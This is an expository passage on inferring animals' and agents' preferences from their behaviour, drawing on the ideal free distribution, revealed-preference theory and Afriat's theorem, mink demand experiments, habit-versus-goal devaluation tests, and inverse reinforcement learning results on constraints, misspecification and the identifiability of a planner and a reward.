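So far the forager has been alone. When other animals use the same places, a good place can become less attractive because many animals use it. Fretwell and Lucas developed the standard model, the *ideal free distribution*, in *On territorial behavior and other factors influencing habitat distribution in birds* (1969). It assumes that animals know how good each habitat is ("ideal") and can settle in any of them ("free"). They spread out until none could do better by moving.

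Suppose an animal can expect to raise 10 − N₁ young in a rich patch with N₁ animals, and 6 − N₂ in a poor patch with N₂. The first four animals should all settle in the rich patch. If there are ten, seven should settle there and three in the poor patch, and each can expect to raise three young. With fourteen, the split is nine and five, and each can expect to raise only one. As the population grows from four to ten to fourteen, the rich patch's share falls from 100 to 70 to 64 per cent, even though an animal there can always expect to raise four more young than one in an equally crowded poor patch.

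In the population of ten, animals in the two patches do equally well, and any of them would do worse by moving. More than twice as many live in the rich patch, but that doesn't mean they are better off there.

An ecologist can still recover the difference between the patches by watching the population grow or shrink. In the example, whenever both patches are in use, the rich one has four more animals than the poor one. Morris (2003), in *How can we apply theories of habitat selection to wildlife conservation*, calls a graph of these paired densities an *isodar*. Its starting point, here 4, is the number of animals that settle in the rich patch before the empty poor one becomes just as attractive. Differences in the amount of resources shift the starting point, and differences in how efficiently animals can use them change the slope.

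Morris describes experiments in which ecologists varied the number of gerbils in an enclosure and let them move through gates into another with the same habitat. The gerbils evened out their numbers, so plotting the number in one enclosure against the number in the other gave a line through zero with a slope of 1, as the theory predicts. Matching habitats are the easy case, though, and Morris knew of no published experiment that had deliberately varied both the amount and the kind of resources.

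Animals often aren't free to settle where they like. Morris notes that when two species prefer the same habitat and the dominant one is abundant, the other may have to live entirely in its second choice. The same can happen within a species. In the *ideal despotic distribution*, which Jones names as the other main model of crowding, dominant animals keep the best places, so those who arrive later do worse. Suppose four pairs of birds hold large territories in a wood and raise three chicks each, while ten pairs crowd into a patch of scrub of the same size and raise one each. A census would count more birds in the scrub, but any pair there would move to the wood if a territory came free.

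### Where animals do badly

The ecologist Beatrice Van Horne warned in 1983 that density can be a misleading indicator of habitat quality. Vickery, Hunter and Wells (1992), in *Is Density an Indicator of Breeding Success*, tested this on three species of sparrow. High territory density was not clearly associated with high breeding success in any of them. Grasshopper sparrows did best in plots of medium density and poorly where territories were sparse. Very low density therefore indicated a bad plot for that species, but the most crowded plot wasn't the best one.

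Dominant neighbours are only one possible reason that density can be a weaker guide to habitat quality. Some birds settle where others of their species already are, so a crowd can form partly because of an earlier crowd. *Potential misuse of avian density as a conservation metric* (2011) gives this as a reason, along with breeding in groups when that changes the risk from predators.

An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals prefer even though they survive or breed less well there than in another available habitat. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects light in much the same way, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. The cue was reliable before there were roads. Whether these mayflies prefer asphalt, or prefer water and mistake asphalt for it, depends on what "preference" means, as it did for Tony, who skipped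 his favourite restaurant because he thought it was closed.

Pérot and Villard (2009), in *Putting density back into the habitat-quality equation*, say that little is known about how common traps are and suggest that density may still reflect habitat quality in most systems.

Both the crowded scrub and a trap can hold many animals that breed badly, but an observer makes a different mistake in each case. Someone who concludes that the birds like the scrub is wrong about their preference, since they would rather be in the wood, where they would also do better. Mayflies really are attracted to the road, so an observer who says so is wrong only in assuming that the road is good for them. Opening up more of the wood would help the birds, but a new pond beside the road may not help mayflies that still find the asphalt more attractive.

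## What do visits reveal when options are limited or costly?

Birds that crowd into scrub because other pairs occupy the wood have chosen the best place available to them, but they may still prefer the wood. Economists face the same problem with shoppers, who buy only what they can afford. Economists therefore record the available alternatives along with the choice. If a person picks x when y was also available, x is *revealed preferred* to y.

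The idea dates to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern demand theory often showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted conditions that an observer could check using only data on purchases. Such conditions are useful whether or not preference is anything more than choice.

### Twenty coins

Suppose an agent gets 20 coins a day and pays for each visit to room A or room B. It likes the rooms equally and always spends half its coins on each. When A costs 2 coins and B costs 1, it makes 5 visits to A and 10 to B. When the prices swap, it makes 10 visits to A and 5 to B. A's share of the visits rises from one third to two thirds, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

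Here, (5, 10) means 5 visits to A and 10 to B. On the day the agent chose (5, 10), it didn't turn down (10, 5), which would have cost 25 coins, more than it could afford. On the other day, it chose (10, 5) and couldn't afford (5, 10). An observer who knows the prices therefore has no reason to think that the agent's preferences changed.

Suppose an agent chooses (8, 4) when A costs 2 coins and B costs 1, and (4, 8) when the prices swap. Each choice costs 20 coins, when the other would have cost only 16. The agent therefore reveals that it prefers (8, 4) to (4, 8) on one day and the opposite on the other. This violates Samuelson's *weak axiom*: if x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is never revealed preferred to x.

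The two choices are inconsistent because, each time, the bundle the agent passed over would have left four coins unspent. When A costs 2, the agent could have added four visits to B to (4, 8) and bought (4, 12), but it chose (8, 4). When the prices swap, it could have added four visits to A to (8, 4) and bought (12, 4), but it chose (4, 8). If more visits are always better, no ranking of the bundles fits both choices. The agent might still have a reason, such as liking whichever room is more expensive because it is exclusive, but the axiom assumes that prices affect only what an agent can afford, not what it wants.

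The weak axiom compares bundles in pairs, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose there are three rooms, and the agent always divides its visits equally between the cheapest and the most expensive:

| Prices of A, B, C | Visits to A, B, C | Cost | Also affordable | Too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5, 0, 5 | 20 | (5, 5, 0) for 15 | (0, 5, 5) for 25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 0 | 20 | (0, 5, 5) for 15 | (5, 0, 5) for 25 |
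| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 5, 5 | 20 | (5, 0, 5) for 15 | (5, 5, 0) for 25 |

No two rows contradict each other, but together they form a circle in which A and C are preferred to A and B, A and B are preferred to B and C, and B and C are preferred to A and C. *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom, 1976) shows that infinitely many patterns of demand pass the weak axiom but fail the strong axiom. The economist Hendrik Houthakker had introduced the strong axiom in 1950 to rule out such circles.

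Economists now usually test a version called the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, which also allows for ties. It forbids any chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A bundle is strictly revealed preferred to another if it was chosen when the other would have cost less.

### What Afriat's theorem recovers

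In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is all that an observer can test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem and give a proof. A finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing, continuous and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the consumer could afford. (Concavity rules out increasing returns, such as each extra visit to a room being worth more than the last.)

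The theorem also gives a recipe for building such a function. Let pₜ be the prices on day t and xₜ the bundle chosen that day, and write pₜ·x for the cost of bundle x at those prices. The observer looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of what the agent chose on day t, and λₜ is roughly what another coin was worth to it. If such numbers exist, a utility function that fits the record is

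U(x) = the smallest, over all days t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

For the agent that splits its coins equally, each day's bundle would be 5 coins over budget on the other day. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 therefore works, because 0 is less than 5. For a visits to A and b visits to B, the recipe then gives U = min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 20.

But the utility function a × b fits the same two days as the function from the recipe, and the two make different predictions. If A's price rises to 5 coins while B costs 1, an agent that maximises a × b will make 2 visits to A and 10 to B. An agent that maximises the recipe's function will spend all 20 coins on B. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the theorem to evaluating models, also notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite record. Passing the test shows that the agent behaves as if it had some consistent ranking. The record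 rules out some rankings, but usually more than one still fits.

Even this requires assuming that the agent always wants more of something. Otherwise, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every record, just as a reward of zero everywhere can explain any optimal agent's behavior. The assumption is reasonable for a shopper's whole basket but less so for visits to a waterhole, since an antelope that has drunk enough doesn't want to drink again. Visits also come in whole numbers, so an agent with a perfectly consistent ranking can fail GARP when its leftover money won't buy another visit. Dziewulski and colleagues report that this problem goes away if the agent can also spend money on something divisible, even if the observer doesn't see it.

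When an agent's choices contradict each other, the observer can measure how badly with Afriat's efficiency index. A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The agent that chose (8, 4) and (4, 8) scores 0.8, because it could have bought the other bundle for 16 of its 20 coins. The agent with three rooms scores 0.75.

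### One budget reveals little

An agent with 20 coins, facing prices of 2 and 1, can afford 121 combinations of whole visits. By choosing (5, 10), it reveals that none of the other 120 is better. The choice doesn't reveal how those 120 compare with one another, except where one includes at least as many visits to each room as another, or anything about (10, 5), which the agent couldn't afford. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, illustrate this with a diagram of one purchase that very different preferences could explain. The range of possible preferences narrows as the observer sees choices under more budgets.

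A single budget can't expose an inconsistent agent either, since a contradiction takes at least two choices. Two budgets may not be much better. Crawford and De Rock describe the economist Stephen Bronars's method of calculating how often an agent spending at random would fail the consistency test. In the example with 20 coins, the agent fails only if it spends more than two thirds of its coins on the more expensive room on both days. If every way of dividing the coins is equally likely, the chance of this is one third on each day, or one ninth overall. An agent with no preferences would therefore pass eight times out of nine, so passing is weak evidence that an agent has any.

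The test also requires knowing the prices. If the observer never knows the price of one of the goods, some set of prices will make any record of choices consistent. Crawford and De Rock credit this result to the economist Hal Varian. The agent that chose (8, 4) and (4, 8) becomes consistent if B actually cost 3 coins on the first day, because (4, 8) would then have cost 32 coins and (8, 4) only 28. For an animal visiting a feeding ground, the effort of a steep climb or the risk of meeting a wolf may take the place of a price. An ecologist who can't measure that effort or risk can't show that any pattern of visits is inconsistent.

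### Options that the agent didn't notice

An agent may not consider every option that is available and affordable. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there, although she would have preferred one on the second page. Because that item was available, the standard method implies that she likes it less than the one she picked.

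An agent's choices reveal nothing about its preferences if the observer assumes nothing about what it notices, because it may have noticed only the option it took. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) extends the point to choices that vary at random. A shopper who buys one brand on 70 per cent of trips may notice only that brand on those trips, whatever they think of the others.

Masatlioglu and colleagues make progress by assuming that removing an option the agent hadn't noticed doesn't change what it notices. This is true of the person searching online, since deleting an item from the second page leaves the first page unchanged. It can fail on a crowded supermarket shelf, where removing one product may make another easier to see.

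Suppose an agent in the hallway of the five-place map goes to room B when B, C and the corridor K are all open. Somebody then locks C, and the agent starts going to K. The standard theory treats this as irrational, since B is still open. But under the assumption of Masatlioglu and colleagues, locking C could change the choice only if the agent had noticed C. It noticed C and still went to B, so it prefers B to C. An agent that keeps choosing B whichever other door somebody locks looks rational, but its choices reveal nothing under this model, because it may never have noticed the other doors.

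Economists who study real markets generally need stronger assumptions. According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), they have typically had to restrict people's preferences, their attention or the kind of variation in the data to distinguish preference from attention. One common assumption, according to *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), is that a price affects how much people like a purchase but not whether they consider it. But a shop that advertises a discount on a large sign expects the lower price to make more people consider buying.

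### Mink and weighted doors

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested how hard captive mink would work to reach things that farms don't provide. Eight males and eight females each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six of these each offered something different: a pool of water, a second nest site, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel, or novel objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to measure how much the mink valued extra space alone.

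The mink entered each compartment through a one-way door. The researchers weighted the doors with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for seven days. The mink lived in the apparatus throughout, so they couldn't avoid the effort by waiting for free access later.

Mason and colleagues calculated several measures of value from the visits. The *reservation price* is the heaviest door a mink will push to reach something. *Elasticity* is how steeply visits fall as the price rises, measured as the slope of the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of price. The agent that splits its 20 coins equally has an elasticity of 1 for both rooms, because doubling a room's price halves its visits. The two rooms therefore have the same elasticity even on a day when the agent visits one twice as often as the other. The researchers also calculated the total effort the mink made to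 reach each compartment and the *consumer surplus*, an area under the demand curve that estimates how much more effort the mink would have made than they had to. The pool ranked first on every measure.

An observer who judged by time spent would have ranked the pool much lower. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews studies in which mink had free access to a water bath. In one study, 28 young mink were in or around the bath in only 1.4 per cent of observations, and another study found the same figure for adults. This isn't surprising if mink use water much as the antelope does, in short but important visits.

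Making the doors heavier also affected different measures of pool use differently. The mink went to the pool less often but stayed longer, so their total time there didn't change. Vinke and colleagues report that the mink also swam more often per visit. An observer counting visits would think that the mink were giving up the pool, while one counting swims might think that they were compensating for going less often.

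Most of the mink could push even the heaviest door for several of the compartments, so a second experiment used sixteen other mink and weights of up to 3 kilograms, and also put food behind a door for comparison. On average, the heaviest door that a mink would open was 2,062 grams for food, 2,000 for the bath and 1,281 for toys. A female mink weighs about 1,000 grams and a male about 1,800. The experiment is about as direct a test as anyone has made of whether visits measure value, and it found no relationship between how much the mink used a resource when they could reach it freely and the heaviest door they would open for it.

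Measuring how hard animals work for access ranks only the resources the experimenter offers, and the original seven compartments didn't include a running wheel. When other researchers made mink press a lever between 5 and 60 times for access, demand for a wheel was as inelastic as demand for water. Averages can also hide differences between animals. In one of the studies that Vinke and colleagues review, 14 of 40 mink never entered the bath.

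Mason and colleagues looked for independent evidence by locking 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measuring the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink couldn't reach food and by 34 per cent when they couldn't reach the pool, but it didn't rise when they couldn't reach the second nest site or the empty compartment, so being locked out probably wasn't stressful in itself. But a later study found no significant rise when mink lost their bath, and Vinke and colleagues suggest that the mink in the original experiment may have drunk less without the pool, which can also raise cortisol. They conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that using a bath makes mink want one. If so, the weight a mink will push to reach a pool shows how much it values swimming once it has tried it, and a farm mink that has never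 seen a pool may not miss it.

### Forbidden or disliked?

An agent may never visit a room for reasons other than disliking it. If an optimal agent on the five-place map never enters room B, it may be obeying a rule, it may find B unpleasant, or it may have something better to do in A.

A *constrained Markov decision process* represents rules separately from rewards. It adds a cost c(s, a) to each state and action and requires the agent to keep the expected total within a limit:

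Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ limit

where ρ is the occupancy measure. To forbid room B, the modeller gives being in B a cost of 1, gives everything else a cost of 0, and sets the limit to 0.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that an agent with a limit on cost can behave exactly like an agent with no limit whose reward is the original reward minus a penalty for each unit of cost. The result applies to agents with a bonus for randomness, if they can satisfy the limit with room to spare.

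Suppose an entropy-regularised agent in the hallway repeatedly chooses between rooms B and C, with λ equal to 1. Entering B is worth 2 and entering C is worth 0, so without restrictions it would choose B 88 per cent of the time. If a rule limits B to at most half its visits, the agent goes there exactly half the time and looks indifferent to an observer who doesn't know about the rule. An agent with no rule but a penalty of 2 for entering B would also go there half the time, because the penalty would make the rooms equally good.

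The two explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If the rule is relaxed to allow 60 per cent, the constrained agent will go to B 60 per cent of the time, while the indifferent agent will stay at 50. Changing the dynamics can also distinguish them. Suppose that half of all attempts to enter B now land the agent in C. The rule no longer restricts the constrained agent, which will try for B 73 per cent of the time and reach it 37 per cent of the time. The indifferent agent will still try half the time and reach B only 25 per cent of the time.

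*Constraint inference* means trying to work out the rule from behaviour. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Malik and colleagues (2021) assume that the observer already knows the reward and has to learn only the constraints. In the example, an observer who knew that B was worth 2 more than C would expect 88 per cent of visits to go to B, and could infer from the actual 50 per cent that something was limiting the agent's visits to B.

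Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse case, in which the constraints are known and the reward is unknown. They show that constraints generally make the reward harder to identify. Suppose the observer knows that the rule allows at most half the visits to B, and the agent goes there half the time. B may be worth 2 more than C, 200 more, or exactly the same. All three would produce the same visits, because the rule hides how often the agent would visit B without it. An observer who doesn't know the rule either has even less information. They also prove that a reward inferred from constrained behaviour is guaranteed to work under new dynamics and new constraints only if the observer has identified it up to a constant.

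The 20 coins are the same kind of constraint, with the prices as the costs and 20 as the limit. Economists can learn more from their version because they know the prices and see them change. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Revealed Preferences And Passive Stochastic Optimization*, brings their method into inverse reinforcement learning by using Afriat's theorem to test whether an agent is maximising any utility function within its constraints. If it is, the method returns a set of utility functions that fit the agent's choices, whereas many other algorithms return a single reward. Krishnamurthy applies this to a "cognitive radar", which adapts its actions to its target, and reconstructs the radar's utility from those actions. The monograph also develops a statistical test for noisy records of the actions.

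Utility functions of this kind can describe agents that a fixed reward for each room can't. If every visit to A earned one fixed reward and every visit to B another, an agent with 20 coins would spend them all on the room with more reward per coin, and would split them only if the rooms tied. A tie requires a visit to A to be worth twice a visit to B when A costs 2 and B costs 1, and half as much when the prices swap. No single pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, so fixed rewards can't explain the agent that made 5 visits to A and 10 to B on one day and the reverse on the other. The utility function from Afriat's recipe explains both days because further visits to a room can be worth less once the agent has been there often enough.

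## Can habit and error be told from preference?

Prices and locked doors limit an agent's options, but the agents described so far have mostly used the options they had to get what they wanted. Real agents also go to places out of habit, by mistake or because they give in to temptation. Suppose an agent on the five-place map has walked from the hallway H through the corridor K to room A every day for a year. Its visits look the same whether it goes because it wants what is in A or because being in the hallway now sets off the walk.

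### Making the food unwanted

Psychologists distinguish habit from preference with a test called *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward unwanted, and then let the animal do the task again without rewards. An animal that was working for the reward should now work less, while one acting out of habit should carry on as before, because the situation itself triggers the response.

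Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two such experiments on hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing the food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

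Both groups had an aversion, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The test also had to take place without food, because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that to stop. These rats pressed less without getting any pellets, so they must have remembered which food the lever produced.

More training can remove this sensitivity. In 1982 Adams found that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an earlier experiment by Adams in which five days of training were enough. The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others when tested without food, but less once the lever delivered pellets again. So they did dislike the pellets, although their pressing in the first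 test hadn't shown it.

Whether a behavior becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. In Nelson's experiments, habits developed as the rats settled into a steady rate of pressing. When a change in the size or timing of rewards disrupted that rate, even rats with long training responded to the food's value again. An observer therefore can't assume that a long-standing pattern of visits is a habit.

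A rat may also keep working because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the reward. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with the order reversed for half of them. After a session in which this earned sugar water, half the rats immediately received lithium chloride, which causes illness. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had received the drug immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after being ill also cut back on the first action, which would otherwise have looked like a habit.

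### People who keep pressing

Habits have been much harder to produce in people by the same method. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. The main success came in 2009, when Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks over one day or three days, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

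Three later teams failed to reproduce this difference. Two of them, one led by Pool and the other by Gera, found that most people in both groups kept pressing, and concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they could save it for later. Or they may have pressed because they were bored.

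To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. Of the 107 students they analysed, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 trained for twelve blocks over three days. The students then got a message that one prize would cost them money from then on. Both groups pressed much less for that prize, and the amount of training made no significant difference to how strongly they favoured the other one. A cluster analysis put 77 per cent of the long-trained students and 56 per cent of the others in a group that clearly adjusted to the change. If longer training had created habits, the long-trained students should have been less likely to adjust.

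Students also tended to adjust less if the message separated their ratings of the two prizes less, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams. These correlations are modest, so people's continued liking for the snack probably doesn't explain all the pressing. An explicit warning about losing money may also prompt people to think before they press, which would hide a habit. But the results make it hard to argue that one day of training made most people's behaviour habitual.

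Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a different test, in which pressing prevents a reward, also failed to show the expected effect of training. This may be because people form habits but override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act very quickly but pursued their goals when they had longer to prepare.

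### Yesterday's visits and today's

Economists who study employment or shopping usually can't devalue an outcome, but they may have records of the same people over many years. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. In the early 1980s the economist James Heckman distinguished two explanations for patterns like this. Under *state dependence*, the past experience itself changes what happens later, for example because people lose skills while out of work. Under the other explanation, people differ in lasting ways, including in their tastes, and these differences affect both years.

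Suppose many agents choose between rooms B and C every day. In one population, half the agents choose B on 80 per cent of days and the other half on 20 per cent, regardless of what they did before. In a second population, all the agents are alike, and each repeats its previous choice 68 per cent of the time. In both populations, half of all visits are to B, and an agent that went to B yesterday has a 68 per cent chance of going there today. An observer who knows only how often agents visit each room overall and how their choices vary from one day to the next therefore can't tell the populations apart.

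A third day of observations can help tell habit from lasting tastes. Among agents that went to C on the first day and B on the second, 50 per cent go to B on the third in the population with lasting tastes, compared with 68 per cent in the population with habits. When tastes are fixed, an agent's next choice is predicted by how often it chose B, not how recently. However, tastes that drift over time would, like habit, make recent visits more informative than old ones.

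Stronger evidence comes from an outside event that changes where agents have been without changing their tastes. If somebody locks B for a day, everyone has to go to C. The day after, half the agents with lasting tastes will go to B as usual, but only 32 per cent of the agents that tend to repeat themselves will.

Even then, state dependence isn't always habit in the psychologists' sense. For example, mink that want a bath only because they have used one before have acquired a preference.

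### Counts that hide the past

A *history-dependent* agent bases its actions on what happened earlier as well as on its present state. Even a perfect occupancy measure can't reveal whether an agent is history-dependent. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, when visits are discounted, every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. An observer gets that memoryless policy by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for s, as before. The earlier result that only one policy fits each occupancy measure therefore applies only among memoryless policies.

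The equivalence holds because the flow of visits into each state depends on how often the agent takes each action in the other states, not on when or why it does so. In the example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent has one state and can stay or stop. Suppose it always stays three times and then stops. If γ is 0.9, its discounted counts are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for staying and 0.729 for stopping. A memoryless agent that stops with probability 0.729/3.439, or 21 per cent, has the same counts. But the first agent always stops on its fourth move, while the second does so about 10 per cent of the time.

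On the five-place map, one agent might alternate between rooms B and C, returning to the hallway each time. A second tosses a coin in the hallway to choose the next room, and a third goes back to the room it has just left nine times out of ten. In the long run, all three spend half their time in the hallway and a quarter in each room. The alternating agent may want variety and the repeating one may have a habit, but judged by visit frequency alone, both look indifferent between the rooms.

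An observer could quickly detect them from the order of visits. Laroche and colleagues prove that the matching memoryless policy could produce any finite path the original agent might take, so no finite record rules it out with certainty. But the chance that the coin-tosser would switch rooms twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

The theorem assumes that an agent's memory resets at the start of each recorded run, but a habit that grows over months carries over from one run to the next. If the observer pools the runs, a single memoryless policy can still reproduce the combined counts, so those counts would not show that the habit grew.

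One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. "In the hallway after leaving B" and "in the hallway after leaving C" then become different states, and the alternating agent's behaviour is obvious from its counts. Yamaguchi and colleagues took a similar approach in 2018 when they applied inverse reinforcement learning to roundworms on a surface with a temperature gradient. They found that well-fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change.

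SWIRL, a method Ke and colleagues described in 2025, divides an animal's behaviour into periods with different reward functions and lets decisions depend on recent history. It modelled animal behaviour better than versions without history. This doesn't necessarily indicate habit, since an animal that has just drunk has a good reason to go elsewhere.

A habit also doesn't always depend on recent history. If standing in the hallway is enough to send an agent to room A, its policy is memoryless, and a complete record of its movements looks just like that of an agent that wants A. Only something like a devaluation test could distinguish the two agents.

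### False beliefs and temptation

An agent can also visit the wrong place while pursuing a goal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. It represents temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, the agent takes $100 now rather than $110 tomorrow, because the larger sum is worth only $55 to it today. It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes it will take the $100 instead.

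In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Suppose the doughnuts are worth 10 when she arrives and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 4 on arrival and 12 a step later. From her starting point, the shop is four steps away and the café seven. With k at 1, the doughnuts are worth

10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67

and the café is worth

4/8 + 12/9 = 1.83

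so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now three steps away, is worth only 3.4. Alice goes in, because she is what Evans and colleagues call a *naive* agent, one that doesn't foresee its own change of mind.

Beth has the same preferences, but she is *sophisticated*, meaning she predicts her future choices correctly. She takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. If the detour puts the café ten steps away, the café is still worth 1.36 to her at the start, twice as much as the doughnuts. Somebody who didn't know about the temptation might think she liked long walks. She could also take this route because of a false belief, if she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

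Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by one agent, which ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that left out temptation implied that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could account for the café trip only as random noise. The 0.59 is hardly conclusive, and it rose when the researchers assumed in advance that very noisy behaviour was less likely, so the result depends partly on assumptions about how erratic people are.

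The researchers also showed the two routes to 120 people who had seen earlier trips suggesting that the agent preferred the café. On average, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Their interpretation was apparently similar to the model's, but this doesn't settle what Alice wants. The model defines her preference as what she would choose if neither meal were closer in time, which gives more weight to her plans than to her choice at the shop door.

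### Using the wrong model of error

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent is optimal or makes random mistakes of a particular kind, so they leave out habit and temptation. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which departures from these assumptions still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer a reward with the right consequences.

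They find that an observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal has no guarantee of inferring its preferences correctly if the agent departs from that assumption at all. The *Boltzmann-rational* model is more robust. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently it chooses well. An observer who uses this model will still identify the best policies if the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. If the observer instead assumes an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus for randomness, the ranking is correct only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the size of that bonus.

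Temptation violates even the weaker condition. If an agent chooses doughnuts twice as often as the café, an observer using the Boltzmann model with β at 1 will infer that doughnuts are worth log 2 (about 0.69) more. If the agent actually prefers the café but keeps giving in, that inference is backwards, and more such trips will make the observer more confident in it.

An observer who correctly models the agent's mistakes can still infer the wrong preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes a reward of 10 now rather than 20 two steps later, because the later reward is worth only 5 to it now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward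 is less than about 12.3, since otherwise the agent would have waited.

These results require the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, or exactly the right ranking. In practice, a small error in the model might lead to only a small mistake. In their later work, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

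### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who hasn't chosen a model of human error in advance can't learn it from the same behaviour as the reward without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts from it.

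For the agent that walks from the hallway to room A and then alternates between A and the corridor, all these pairs produce the same policy:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in A, 0 elsewhere | Chooses the highest return |
| −1 in A, 0 elsewhere | Chooses the lowest return |
| 0 everywhere | Produces this policy whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move the policy makes, 0 for others | Chooses the highest immediate reward |
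| −1 for each move the policy makes, 0 for others | Chooses the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because they only restate the policy. The same construction works for any policy. The ambiguity is worse than for an agent known to be fully rational, whose behaviour rules out at least some rewards. Without that assumption, every reward function fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the observed behaviour.

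Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. If a pair fits the policy, running its planner on its reward generates that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, which makes it nearly as simple as any pair that fits.

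A sensible account of a human being would probably be longer than the others. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify how strong each such bias is, and therefore how far each choice departs from what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, but they present this as a conjecture. On the five-place map, by contrast, the sensible pair is about as simple as the others.

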